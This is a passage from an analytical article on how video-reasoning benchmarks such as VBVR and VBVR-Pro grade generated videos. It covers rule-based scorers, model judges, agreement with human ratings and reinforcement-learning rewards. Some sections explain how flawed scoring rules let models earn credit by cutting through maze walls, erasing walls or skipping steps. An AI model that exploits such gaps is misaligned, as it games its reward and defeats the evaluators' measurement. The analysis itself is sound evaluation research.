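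Wang and colleagues rejected many ideas during this process. They excluded collisions with friction because a tiny difference in the starting conditions can lead to a very different result. They also excluded predicting a person's next pose, which has no single right answer, and tracing signals through logic circuits, which their scorers couldn't follow reliably on video. A benchmark graded entirely by rules therefore covers only the part of visual reasoning that rules can grade. The tasks included can change, however. VBVR left out Sudoku, partly because one wrong cell would make the whole answer a failure, but its successor includes it.

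That successor, VBVR-Pro by Xu and colleagues, has 300 tasks, half of them reworked from VBVR and half new. Its scorers cover the 100 tasks in its benchmark. For every problem, the generator stores a metadata file with the problem specification, the complete solution, the properties of the main objects and the random seed, a number that lets a program recreate the same problem later.

Xu and colleagues reviewed all 300 generators by looking at samples and checking the solvers. An error in a solver could make the scorer reject correct answers every time. Video-Reason, the research group behind both suites, has released the scorers' code, so other researchers can look for such errors too.

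### Finding objects in images and video

The scorers in VBVR-Pro mostly use computer-vision methods that are older than today's multimodal models:

- **Colour segmentation** selects the pixels in a chosen range of colours. The program usually describes colours by hue, saturation and brightness (HSV), because a darker green then keeps the same hue as a lighter one.
- **Contour detection** traces the outline of each patch of colour. The outline gives the object's shape, area and position.
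- **Character recognition** reads numbers and labels in the picture.
- **Tracking** links an object's positions from frame to frame to reconstruct its path.

To track a green agent through a maze, the program selects the green pixels in each frame, finds their centre and joins the centres into a path. It can then work out which maze cells the path enters.

The output may need preparation before it can be scored. Sora 2, for example, makes only wide or tall videos, while many VBVR puzzles are square. This mismatch would throw off every position, so Wang and colleagues add a plain border to the opening image before giving it to the model, then remove the border from the finished video.

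A scorer that extracts objects from an image can distinguish a small shift from a missing object, a difference that a pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss. Suppose the correct image contains a black square, 40 pixels wide, on a white background. If a model draws the square 20 pixels too far to the right, its image differs from the correct one in 1,600 pixels, the same number as if it had left the square out. The object-based scorer finds a black square of the right size in nearly the right place in the first case and no square in the second.

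Xu and colleagues give a similar reason for avoiding pixel comparisons where they can: a correct answer may be slightly displaced or drawn in a different style. Comparing objects also makes a low score easier to explain, because the scorer can report which check failed.

Pixel comparisons are still useful for checking that something has stayed the same. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on mazes and similar puzzles with a reward based in part on how much of the first frame's background is unchanged in later frames. Without this check, a model could open a route by making a wall disappear.

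Designers sometimes build a scorer around a property that is easy to detect instead of the one they care about. In VBVR's sorting task, the model must group shapes by type, but the scorer checks whether they are grouped by colour. This works only if each type of shape has its own colour.

A scorer can also use a neural network for extraction. For robot navigation, Liu and colleagues had no list of correct steps, only a reference video from a real robot. They used a fixed image model to turn each frame into a list of numbers and rewarded videos whose numbers were close to those of the reference. The calculation follows a fixed formula, but the numbers don't correspond to particular objects, so a low score is harder to explain.

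### Adding checks or multiplying them

The simplest way to combine checks is a weighted sum. In VBVR's sorting task, the model must arrange shapes in a line, grouped by type and ordered by size. Grouping, ordering and preserving the shapes each count for 30% of the score, and alignment counts for 10%. Suppose there are two groups of three shapes, and the only error is that the last two shapes in one group are swapped. One of the four neighbouring pairs within the groups is then wrong, so the model gets three-quarters of the marks for ordering and a total of 0.925.

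This suits soft criteria, which an answer can meet to varying degrees. Even here, the sum may be higher than the score a person would give. Wang and colleagues told human raters to give 3 out of 5 to an arrangement with one badly ordered group.

A weighted sum is a poor way to enforce a hard constraint, a rule that a valid solution can't break. In VBVR's obstacle task, avoiding obstacles counts for 15% of the score. An agent that reaches the goal but is on an obstacle at a fifth of its recorded positions still scores 0.97 out of 1.

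The scorer for another VBVR task doesn't check the main rule, which is that the agent must follow the direction of the arrows as it travels through a network from a start to a goal. Keeping the colours of the start and goal counts for 50% of the score, reaching the goal for 35% and moving without large jumps for 15%. By these weights, an agent that ignores every arrow can earn full marks, and a video in which nothing moves gets 0.65.

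Wang and colleagues write in a summary for the ICML conference that every VBVR task has a mathematically checkable correct outcome. Even if this is true, a scorer might check only part of the outcome.

Multiplying check scores penalizes a broken rule more than adding them does. Xu and colleagues use weighted sums for soft criteria and multiply the checks for hard constraints. Each hard constraint becomes a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that scales the rest of the score. If an answer completely fails one of three equally weighted checks and passes the others, a weighted sum gives it 0.67 and a product gives it 0.

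Multiplying check scores can be too harsh, because small deductions compound. An answer that gets 0.8 on each of three checks has an average of 0.8 but a product of 0.51. Most of the published gates therefore have a minimum value, so that failing one check doesn't remove the whole score. For example, a gate of 0.4 + 0.6 × check is always at least 0.4.

Scores are lower on VBVR-Pro's newer benchmark than on VBVR's. HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, averaged 0.273 on VBVR's and 0.054 on VBVR-Pro's, and Google's Veo 3.1 averaged 0.480 and 0.309. Stricter scoring may explain part of the drop, but the benchmarks also contain different tasks, so these figures can't show how much of the drop is due to scoring.

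Partial credit also helps in training, because a weak model might otherwise get 0 for every rollout in a group. Liu and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum for their mazes:

reward = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × share of steps before the first mistake + 0.2 × maze fidelity

Exact match is 1 if the agent follows the whole shortest route and 0 otherwise. Maze fidelity is the background check described above. On a ten-step route, an agent that takes six correct steps and then a wrong turn gets 0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if the maze stays intact. An agent that never moves gets 0.2. If the maze has two equally short routes, an agent that takes the one not stored as the solution loses points, as it would with BabyVision-Gen's judge.

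### The key-and-door maze

Both VBVR and VBVR-Pro contain a maze in which the agent must collect a coloured key and then go to the door of the same colour. The two scorers for this task show what difference the combination rule makes.

The VBVR scorer gives 30% of the score for moving away from the start, 35% for collecting the key, 25% for reaching the right door and 10% for doing these in the right order. The key counts as collected only if it disappears after the agent reaches it. If the agent moves less than 30 pixels from the start, the score is 0. If it misses the key, it also gets no credit for the door or the order, so the score is at most 0.30.

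The published procedure doesn't check for walls, so an agent that goes straight through them to the key and then to the door can get a perfect score. The instructions for human raters do penalise wall crossings, and several crossings should reduce the rating to 2 out of 5.

The VBVR-Pro scorer uses this formula instead:

score = trajectory × (0.4 + 0.6 × wall check) × (0.4 + 0.6 × key check)

The trajectory score is the average of three measures: how close the agent stays to the shortest route, how much of that route it covers, and whether it moves continuously instead of jumping. The wall check starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for each wall cell the agent enters, down to a minimum of 0.4. The key check is 1 if the agent reaches the key and 0.25 if it doesn't.

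Suppose an agent has a trajectory of 0.9, enters two wall cells and misses the key:

- The wall check is 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.7, so its gate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82.
- The key check is 0.25, so its gate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55.
- The score is 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.55, or about 0.41.

The next table compares the two scorers. It assumes a trajectory of 0.9 in every row and, for VBVR, that the agent moves far enough from the start and reaches the right door.

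| Run | VBVR | VBVR-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks no rules | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| Enters two wall cells | 1.00 | 0.738 |
| Enters four or more wall cells | 1.00 | 0.576 |
| Misses the key | 0.30 | 0.495 |
| Misses the key and enters two wall cells | 0.30 | 0.406 |
| Misses the key and enters four or more wall cells | 0.30 | 0.317 |

The newer scorer is stricter about walls, as intended, but more lenient about a missed key. In practice, the difference for a missed key may be smaller than the table shows, because skipping the key usually means skipping part of the route, which lowers the trajectory score.

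The third row is the difficult case because the wall check reaches its minimum at the fourth wall cell, so the wall gate never falls below 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. An agent that collects the key with a trajectory score of 0.9 gets 0.576 whether it enters four wall cells or forty. If its trajectory score is above about 0.78, its final score stays above 0.5.

An agent that crossed the maze in a straight line would probably get a low trajectory score because it would leave the shortest route, but one that followed the route and cut every corner could still get a high score.

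Xu and colleagues interpret a score above 0.5 to mean only that the attempt wasn't a complete failure, not that the agent solved the maze. A person might well judge an agent that keeps cutting through walls the same way, so 0.576 is a defensible score for that one video.

The ranking of videos is harder to defend. Suppose another agent obeys the walls and follows the correct route but stops 40% of the way along it, before reaching the key. Its trajectory score is (1 + 1 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.8, and its overall score is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. If both videos were rollouts for the same problem, training would favour the one where the agent goes through walls over the one where it obeys them but doesn't finish.

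The formula also does not separately check whether the agent reaches the door. If an agent collects the key and stops two-thirds of the way along the route, its trajectory value could be (1 + 1 + 0.67) ÷ 3, giving a score of 0.89 without reaching the door. An agent that never moves could get 0.37 because it stays on the route and makes no jumps, whereas VBVR's scorer would give it 0. These figures assume that the closeness measure depends only on where the agent has been, and the code may contain safeguards that the formula omits.

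### Grading the process and the result

Xu and colleagues consider the final state sufficient for scoring 209 of their 300 tasks, such as completing a Sudoku grid. The other 91 also require intermediate states, because a model could show the correct final state without a valid way of reaching it.

In one task that needs both, a black ball must absorb smaller coloured balls one at a time, from smallest to largest. The black ball grows each time, and at the end only it should remain. The scorer finds the balls in the first frame by colour and outline and records their areas. It then follows each coloured ball through the video. If a ball disappears while touching the black one, the scorer counts it as absorbed.

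Half of the score comes from the final state and half from the eating:

score = 0.5 × final state + 0.5 × eating

final state = size match × (0.5 + 0.25 × balls gone + 0.25 × clean picture)

The size match compares the black ball's area with the area expected from the balls it should have absorbed. It multiplies all the other terms, so the final-state score is 0 if the black ball is missing. "Balls gone" is the share of coloured balls that have disappeared, and "clean picture" falls if stray patches of colour remain.

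The eating term averages the scores of all the coloured balls. For each ball, the scorer gives 25% for eating it in the right order, 25% for the black ball's arrival and contact, 30% for the right amount of growth, and 20% if the balls not yet eaten stay in place. A ball that is never eaten scores 0.

Here is how the formula would grade four videos with four coloured balls each:

| Video | Final state | Eating | Score |
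|---|---|---|---|
| Eats all four in the right order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eats all four, with two in the wrong order | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| Eats three correctly and leaves the largest | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Jumps from the first frame to the correct ending | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The third row uses an assumed size match of 0.6 because the black ball would be too small. The process matters because a scorer that looked only at the final frame would give the video in the last row full marks.

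The second row is a weakness because the scorer treats the puzzle's central rule, eating the balls in order of size, as a soft criterion. The score could be as high as 0.875 even if all four balls were eaten out of order. It might be lower in practice, because eating the wrong ball could also make the black ball grow by the wrong amount. If the growth check also failed for every ball, the score would be about 0.73, still well above 0.5.

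Xu and colleagues combine process and result differently in another task, in which a ball rolls along a curved path to a target:

score = final position × (0.2 + 0.8 × path) × (0.6 + 0.4 × scene)

The path term is the share of frames in which the ball is on the path, multiplied by checks that the ball moves forward and passes through intermediate positions. The scene term measures whether the background and other objects stay the same. If the ball jumps straight to the target, the path term is 0 and the score is at most 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the equivalent shortcut in the ball-eating task.

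Multiplication is the better choice for the rolling ball, because reaching the target has little value if the ball didn't roll there. The same argument seems to apply to the ball-eating task, where the coloured balls should disappear by being eaten.

### What the task determines and what designers choose

Some parts of these formulas follow directly from the task: the position of the walls, the shortest route, the order of the balls and the expected size of the black ball. Two programmers working separately should get the same values for these.

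A task's rules do not determine the scorer's weights, floors or distance limits. For example, the rules of a maze do not specify that entering a wall cell should reduce the wall check by 0.15, or that the reductions should stop after four cells. Xu and colleagues describe their weights as "human-designed and carefully calibrated".

These choices can change which of two videos scores higher. The agent that cut through walls got 0.576, and the one that stopped before the key got 0.44. If the designers multiplied by the wall check itself instead of by 0.4 + 0.6 × wall check, the first agent would get 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and fall behind the second. Both versions are deterministic and use the same facts about the maze, differing only in how serious the designers consider a wall crossing to be.

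The designers also decide which parts of an instruction matter most. In another VBVR-Pro task, groups of balls merge into one, and a label has to show the total number. If everything is right except the number, the formula gives 0.88. That is far too high if the task is seen as a counting puzzle. But character recognition can misread a correct label, so a heavy penalty would sometimes lower a model's score because of the scorer's mistake.

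In the rolling-ball task, a video can lose up to 40% of its score for changes to the scene. The grey backgrounds that appeared when Xu and colleagues trained with a judge would therefore be penalised, even if the ball moved correctly.

A distance limit set in pixels can make a score depend on the size of the grid. VBVR's obstacle scorer gives partial credit for completion if the agent stops within 80 pixels of the goal. If a grid fills the 512-pixel image, the cells are about 51 pixels wide in a 10-by-10 grid and 102 pixels wide in a 5-by-5 grid. An agent that stops one cell short would therefore get partial credit in the 10-by-10 grid but none in the 5-by-5 grid. A limit measured in cells would avoid this.

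Designers need to compare the scores with human ratings, because metadata can't show whether a weight or a floor is reasonable. Publishing the separate measures also helps readers see what a single score would hide. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rate, precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall, for three kinds of puzzle. On mazes, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 had similar F1 scores, 16.5% and 20.2%, but Sora 2 succeeded on only 3.1% of the mazes and Veo 3.1 on 26.0%. Training still requires a single reward for each rollout, so designers have to decide how much credit to give partial success.

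## Checking scorers and judges against human ratings

A deterministic scorer gives the same score every time but can still measure the wrong thing. For example, one of VBVR's scorers never checks whether the agent follows the arrows, and rerunning it would not reveal the mistake. People have to watch the videos and compare their own ratings with the scores to find it.

### Single outputs and whole models

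Researchers compare graders with people at two levels. Human agreement is how often a grader's verdict on a single output or pair matches the raters' verdicts. Model-level correlation is how closely its ranking of whole models follows the human ranking. A grader can rank models perfectly and still misgrade many of their outputs. Suppose three models make ten videos each:

| Model | Videos people accept | Videos the grader accepts | Correct videos it rejects | Wrong videos it accepts |
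|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The grader ranks the models correctly, and its totals have a correlation of 1.00 with the human totals. Yet 14 of its 30 grades are wrong, about as many as would be expected from coin tosses. The errors mostly cancel out within each total, but each would be a wrong reward if the grades were used in training.

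In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to judge three models' answers to 280 questions involving text, audio, video or images. In each of these four groups, the judge's average scores ranked the models in the same order as three human annotators did, and the researchers conclude that it is reliable for comparing models. This is an easy test, because there were only three models and some of their scores were far apart. In all four groups, the judge gave Gemini 2.5, a model from its own family, a higher average score than the annotators did. Its averages for the other two models were equal to or lower than the annotators' in seven of eight cases.

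The scorers in VBVR passed a larger test of the same type. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* describes a study of nine video generators and 500 problems. Raters saw two videos for the same problem and chose the one that completed the task better, with a tie counting as half a win for each. The study also collected five separate ratings of every video for task completion, reasoning and visual quality. If these clearly contradicted a pairwise choice, the researchers changed the choice. They then compared each generator's share of wins in the human choices with its share based on the scorers. The Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order, was above 0.9 both for task types in the suite's training data and for new ones.

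These are the same scorers that ignore arrows and, in the key-and-door maze, walls. The high correlation didn't expose those gaps, probably because a flaw in one task has little effect on an average across 100 tasks. A generator whose agents don't pass through walls is also likely to do better on what the scorer does check. The nine generators were also fairly easy to rank, since the team's own model, trained on VBVR tasks, scored 0.685 on the benchmark and the weakest two scored 0.273. The study reports no figure for agreement on single videos or pairs.

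### The VBVR-Pro study

For VBVR-Pro, Xu and colleagues measured agreement pair by pair. Eight video generators attempted all 100 tasks in the benchmark, with five problems per task, which produced 4,000 videos. The researchers took one problem from each task for the human study. Eight videos of the same problem make 28 pairs, so there were 2,800 pairs in all, and ten people rated each pair. They rated the two videos separately, on four levels:

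- **L0:** fully correct.
- **L1:** minor errors that don't affect success.
- **L2:** major errors, but a real attempt at the task.
- **L3:** complete failure.

The researchers then turned each person's two ratings into one vote for the video with the better level, or a tie if the levels were the same. They separated ties at failure, with both videos at L3, from ties above failure, because most of the videos were complete failures and a single tie category would have mixed pairs of failures with pairs of good solutions.

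The scorer and the judges give scores from 0 to 1 instead of levels, so the study converts these into the same four verdicts. If two scores differ by more than 0.05, the video with the higher score wins. Otherwise the videos tie, either above failure if their average score is over 0.5 or at failure if it is 0.5 or lower. Per-vote agreement is the share of the ten votes that match the grader's verdict, averaged over all pairs.

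Take the two earlier maze videos. In the first, the agent cuts through walls, and in the second, it obeys them but stops before the key. Suppose that two raters prefer the first video, five prefer the second, one votes for a tie above failure and two vote for a tie at failure. The table shows how four graders would do, the last two of them imaginary judges:

| Grader | First video | Second video | Verdict | Agreement |
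|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBVR-Pro's formula | 0.576 | 0.44 | First wins | 0.2 |
| The same formula with a harsher wall penalty | 0.36 | 0.44 | Second wins | 0.5 |
| Lenient judge | 0.82 | 0.80 | Tie above failure | 0.1 |
| Strict judge | 0.23 | 0.20 | Tie at failure | 0.2 |

No grader could score above 0.5 on this pair, because the raters disagree. Votes like these would also give the designers a reason to prefer the harsher penalty.

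Over all the pairs, the scorer's agreement with the raters was just above 0.60, higher than any judge's. GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.52. Xu and colleagues put the human ceiling, the highest agreement possible given the raters' disagreements with each other, at 0.77. The scorer reached about 78% of that ceiling and GPT-5.5 about 70%. This supports the claim that scorers grade more accurately, but the lead over GPT-5.5 is only about six points, and the scorer's verdict still differs from almost four in ten votes.

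When ranking whole models, the scorer had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.95 on task types in the training data and 1.00 on new task types, where VBVR's older scorer had reached 0.93.

The scorer was also the cheapest grader per evaluation. For commercial judges, the researchers multiplied the provider's price by the amount of text and video processed. For open judges, they multiplied the rental price of a server with H100 graphics processors by the running time. They charged the scorer at the same server rate, although it needs a graphics processor only for character recognition, if at all, so its real cost is lower. The comparison excludes the work of writing 100 scorers, whereas a judge can start with a prompt. That work is worthwhile when a scorer grades many outputs, as in training.

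### Problems with the comparison

The model-level correlations rest on eight generators. For n models without ties, Spearman's correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

With eight models, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking gives a rank correlation of 1 − 24 ÷ 504, or 0.95. A single model two places out of position would give the older scorer's 0.93, so the improvement from 0.93 to 1.00 could reflect the position of just one model. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.95 among eight models. Xu and colleagues don't name the eight generators, so readers can't tell whether they were close in ability or as far apart as those in the earlier study. They also don't report these correlations for the judges, which might have ranked the generators equally well.

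The per-vote figures draw on far more data, but they depend on how the study turns scores into verdicts. It uses the same margin and failure line for every grader, although graders use the scale differently. Human raters put all complete failures on one level, so two failures always tie. A judge that gives two failed videos 0.30 and 0.15 also places both below the failure line, but the conversion records a win for the first video because it counts two failures as a tie only when their scores are nearly the same.

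This probably helps the scorer. Its formulas often multiply the results of several checks, so many failures score close to zero. A judge that gives more partial credit would lose agreement on pairs of failures even if it recognised every failure. A fairer test would use some of the ratings to choose a separate margin and failure line for each grader, then measure agreement on the rest. It might shrink the six-point lead or leave it unchanged.

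The large number of failures creates another problem, because a grader that gave every video 0 would match the raters whenever they failed both videos. If raters put 70% of the videos at L3 and the failures were spread evenly, both videos would fail in about 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of votes, and this grader's agreement would be 0.49. If 80% of the videos failed, its agreement would be 0.64, higher than the scorer's. Xu and colleagues report neither this baseline nor the exact share of failures. The scorer must be doing more than failing every video, because a grader that did so couldn't rank the generators. For the judges, whose rankings the study doesn't report, 0.54 could be well above the baseline or below it.

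Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for such baselines:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, two reviewers and a model judge decided whether answers met 200 criteria. The judge agreed with the reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of the criteria, and the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. The gap was wider in kappa, which was 0.69 and 0.64 for the judge and 0.82 for the reviewers. In most of its errors, the judge marked a criterion as met when it was not.

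A judge with a good reference can come very close to human grades on visual puzzles, even when agreement is measured by kappa. In BabyVision-Gen, where the judge had a reference image, the kappa calculated from the published counts is 0.90, even though most of the drawings were wrong. The VBVR-Pro comparison uses different tasks and four possible verdicts, so its figures aren't comparable with this one.

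Xu and colleagues say that they calibrated the scorers' weights carefully, but not on which data. If they adjusted the weights to match these human ratings, the agreement of 0.60 would be too optimistic, because the same ratings would have been used to tune and test the scorers. Overfitting would be easy with 100 scorers, several weights in each and only eight rated videos per task, though nothing in the study shows that it happened. It would be simple to check the scorers against new ratings, since the benchmark has four more problems per task, with 3,200 videos that nobody rated for this study.

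Even a clean result would not show that the scorer works for reinforcement learning. Each pair in the study comes from two different generators, but a grader in reinforcement learning has to compare rollouts from the same generator, which may differ much less.

### The EnterpriseClawBench audit

An audit from June 2026 found a much larger gap between a judge and people. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseClawBench*, built a benchmark from real requests that employees of an AI start-up had made to AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results. When an output consisted of text, the judge read the text. When it was a web page, slide deck, PDF, spreadsheet or image, the judge looked at screenshots or page images. The researchers compared its scores with human scores on 24 outputs of each kind:

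| | Text | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 0.476 | 0.666 |
| Average judge score | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| Average size of the difference | 0.134 | 0.303 |
| Rank correlation | 0.790 | −0.259 |

The judge was much stricter than people on visual work. Its scores also correlated negatively with human ratings, which means it tended to rank the outputs in the wrong order, and adding a constant to every score would not fix that. With 24 items, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.60 to 0.16, so the judge's scores may have been unrelated to human ratings rather than opposed to them. The interval for text is much higher, about 0.57 to 0.90, so the difference between text and visual work is unlikely to be due to chance.

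A second judge wouldn't have revealed the problem, because when GPT-5.4 rescored 1,428 visual outputs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.866 with Sonnet's. The outputs came from 32 combinations of models and agent software. Some of these combinations were very weak, which makes it easier for judges to agree on the broad order.

The audit shows that a judge's good record on text is not enough reason to trust its grades on images. If Zhong and colleagues had combined the two kinds of output, they would have reported a correlation of 0.263, which would have hidden both the good result on text and the bad one on images. The audit doesn't show that judges fail on visual puzzles, because the quality of a slide deck is partly a matter of taste, while whether a route through a maze crosses a wall is a matter of fact.

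### When raters disagree

A grader's agreement with people means little unless we know how well people agree with one another. VBVR-Pro gives a ceiling of 0.77 for this comparison, but Xu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it, and there are at least two plausible ways. One is to measure how often raters chose the most popular verdict on each pair, which is the best that any grader could do. The other is to measure how often each rater's verdict matched those of the other nine, which is how well a typical person does. If eight raters choose one verdict and the remaining two each choose a different one, the first method gives 0.80 and the second 0.62. A scorer at 0.60 might therefore be about as good as one person if the 0.77 came from the first method, but it would be clearly worse if the 0.77 came from the second.

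He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, recommend comparing a judge with a held-out human. They remove each rater from the panel in turn and measure how well that person agrees with the median of the others. They then measure how well the judge agrees with the median of the whole panel. This is fairer than the usual method, which compares the judge's agreement with a pooled rating to the agreement between individual people. Pooling reduces the effect of individual errors, so the usual method makes agreement easier for the judge than for the human raters.

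They applied the method to three sets of software engineering ratings, which covered code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. In each set, the best judge from the original study did worse overall than the held-out humans. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

He and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for items on which raters agree and items on which they don't. For the notes about code changes, between 45% and 50% of items fell into the group with the least agreement, which a single overall figure had hidden. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) gives another example. Llama 3.3 70B sorted chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. On one question with four categories, its kappa with a human expert was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two experts. But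 when both experts chose the same category, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Part of the difficulty must therefore lie with the judge, although the paper suggests that the categories were simply hard to tell apart. Merging the four categories into two raised the match rate to 85.2%.

Judges sometimes appear to beat people on disputed items, but the way the items were selected can cause this. If researchers pick items on which certain raters disagreed, those raters will necessarily have low agreement on them, while a judge whose ratings played no part in the selection is not affected. To test this, He and colleagues replaced the judge with a person whose ratings had also been left out of the selection. On disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage over the panel as GPT-4-turbo had.

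They propose a single-number summary, Human-Ceiling Agreement. It is 0 for random scores and 1 for a judge that agrees with individual raters as well as they agree with one another. It gives more weight to items on which people agree. VBVR-Pro collected ten ratings per video in every pair, which is more than enough for a held-out comparison and for separate results by level of agreement.

Some researchers now compare a judge's scores with human ratings before they use the judge. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), people first rated about a tenth of the students' written answers in a science task. GPT-4o graded the full set only after it met criteria the researchers had set in advance, including a test against each held-out annotator.

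All these methods assume that every rater has one opinion about each item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that several ratings may be reasonable. A rater might consider both L2 and L3 fair for an agent that cuts through walls, but VBVR-Pro's form accepts only one. If the rater picks one and the judge picks the other, the usual method counts this as an error. The researchers suggest letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. In their test, five commercial models judged whether online comments were toxic, and the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable rating.

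Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this ambiguity from real differences of interpretation and from lapses of attention. Lapses matter particularly for visual puzzles, because the facts of the task can show that a rater was wrong. If an agent crosses a wall for a few frames and most raters miss it, a scorer that correctly lowers its score for the crossing will agree less with the raters. Someone can tell this apart from a bad rule by replaying the disputed videos, but not from the agreement figure alone.

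## Training with rule-based rewards compared with judge rewards

The fourth premise in the case against judges is that training on rewards from rule-based scorers works better than training on rewards from judges. The most direct evidence comes from VBVR-Pro, in which Xu and colleagues trained the same video generator with each kind of reward and changed nothing else. The generator trained on the scorers' rewards did better, but on a benchmark that uses the same scorers.

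### The VBVR-Pro experiment

The starting model was a version of Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open video generator with 5 billion parameters, that Xu and colleagues had already trained on solution videos from their suite. They then used 50,000 problems from 50 tasks to train it further in three separate ways:

- **Supervised training.** The model learns to imitate the correct solution videos.
- **Judge reward.** The model learns by reinforcement, and Qwen3.6-27B, an open multimodal model, grades its videos.
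- **Scorer reward.** The model learns by reinforcement, and each task's scorer grades its videos.

The two reinforcement learning runs used the same algorithm, settings, problems and starting model. With 1,024 videos per step, a run of 2,200 steps required about 2.25 million grades.

The benchmark has 100 tasks. Fifty are the training tasks with new problems, and the other 50 are tasks the model did not see at any stage of its training on the suite.

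### Why rollouts must differ in their decisions

A video generator of this kind starts with random noise and gradually removes it, over 30 steps in this experiment. With the usual deterministic method, the same starting noise always produces the same result. Reinforcement learning needs more variety, so researchers add fresh noise during the process.

The rollouts have to differ in ways that affect the answer. Suppose the correct route through a maze turns right at the first junction, but all 32 rollouts turn left and differ only in details such as the shade of a wall. Their rewards will be nearly equal. If the training program standardises the rewards, it magnifies those small differences, and the model learns about wall shades instead of which way to turn.

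Xu and colleagues found that an older sampling method, Flow-SDE, couldn't provide useful variety without damaging the picture. With little added noise, the rollouts often made the same decision. With more, the backgrounds filled with artifacts and the outlines of objects became distorted. They therefore used Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS), which replaces some of the existing noise instead of adding to it. At each step, the model predicts the finished video and the noise still in it, and CPS combines them as follows:

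next version = (1 − s) × predicted video + s × [cos(ηπ/2) × predicted noise + sin(ηπ/2) × fresh noise]

Here s is the share of noise that should remain after the step, and η sets how much of it is fresh. The squares of the cosine and sine add up to 1, so the total amount of noise stays as planned. Measured by variance, about 2% of the noise is fresh at η = 0.1 and 79% at η = 0.7, the setting used for training. Rollouts at the training setting show visibly different choices, but their shapes and backgrounds stay clean.

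### Scores and training time

The scorer's rewards raised the overall score by 0.078, about twice as much as the judge's rewards did:

| Training | All tasks | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.470 | 0.641 | 0.300 |
| Further supervised training | 0.503 | 0.679 | 0.328 |
| Judge reward | 0.508 | 0.671 | 0.345 |
| Scorer reward | 0.548 | 0.719 | 0.377 |
| Scorer reward, with Flow-SDE | 0.504 | 0.668 | 0.340 |

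Training with the judge's rewards worked little better than further supervised training, and slightly worse on the training tasks. Training with the rule-based scorer's rewards gave the best results on both halves of the benchmark. On unseen tasks, its lead over training with the judge's rewards was largest for spatial problems (0.551 to 0.467), while the two were nearly equal on problems about transforming objects (0.388 to 0.389).

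In the last row, replacing CPS with Flow-SDE lowered the scorer-trained model's score by 0.044, slightly more than the 0.040 difference between the two kinds of reward. The scorer-trained model with Flow-SDE therefore did no better than the judge-trained model with CPS.

Xu and colleagues also looked at how the scorer's rewards changed the model's behaviour. In a colour-sequence puzzle, the starting model settled on the wrong colour, blue, in the first few denoising steps. The trained model began with purple, also wrong, but changed course at step 6 and ended with the correct pink. In one maze, the starting model's agent jumped between disconnected places and scored 0.22, while the trained model's agent followed a connected route and scored 0.87. These examples suggest real improvement over the starting model, but they don't include the judge-trained model, which might have improved in the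 same way.

The scorer's advantage in training time is clearer. On 128 H800 GPUs, training took 5.1 days with the scorer and 8.3 days with the judge. The scorer runs on CPUs, so it can grade one batch of videos while the GPUs generate the next. The judge needs GPUs too, and Xu and colleagues reserved half of the GPU memory for it. In 5.1 days, the judge run would have completed only about 1,350 of its 2,200 steps.

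### The grey backgrounds

The judge-trained model's score stopped rising early in training and dropped temporarily around steps 400 to 500, when its videos developed the grey backgrounds mentioned earlier. With η = 0.9 in the test, the grey tint appeared at step 400, was strongest at step 500 and had mostly disappeared by step 600.

Xu and colleagues think the tint could persist because the judge didn't reliably penalise it. The scorers do penalise it, which is why the benchmark score fell. The study doesn't show that the judge gave higher rewards to grey backgrounds. The model may have drifted towards them while the judge ignored the change, in which case it wasn't exploiting the reward.

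The model still handled the foreground objects mostly correctly, but it produced nearly white backgrounds when the researchers sampled its videos deterministically or with little fresh noise. The fault therefore affected visual fidelity more than reasoning, and it depended on the sampling method.

The model's recovery is harder to explain, since the judge and the training settings stayed the same. The judge may have lowered its scores once the tint became strong enough, or later updates may have happened to reverse the drift. Either way, the tint had mostly disappeared with 1,600 steps left, so it can't by itself explain the gap at the end of training.

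### The same scorers give the rewards and the test scores

The comparison favours the model trained with rule-based rewards over the judge-trained model, because the same programs supply the rule-based rewards and the test scores on the 50 training tasks. If one of these programs has a bad rule, training teaches the model to follow it, and doing so raises the model's benchmark score.

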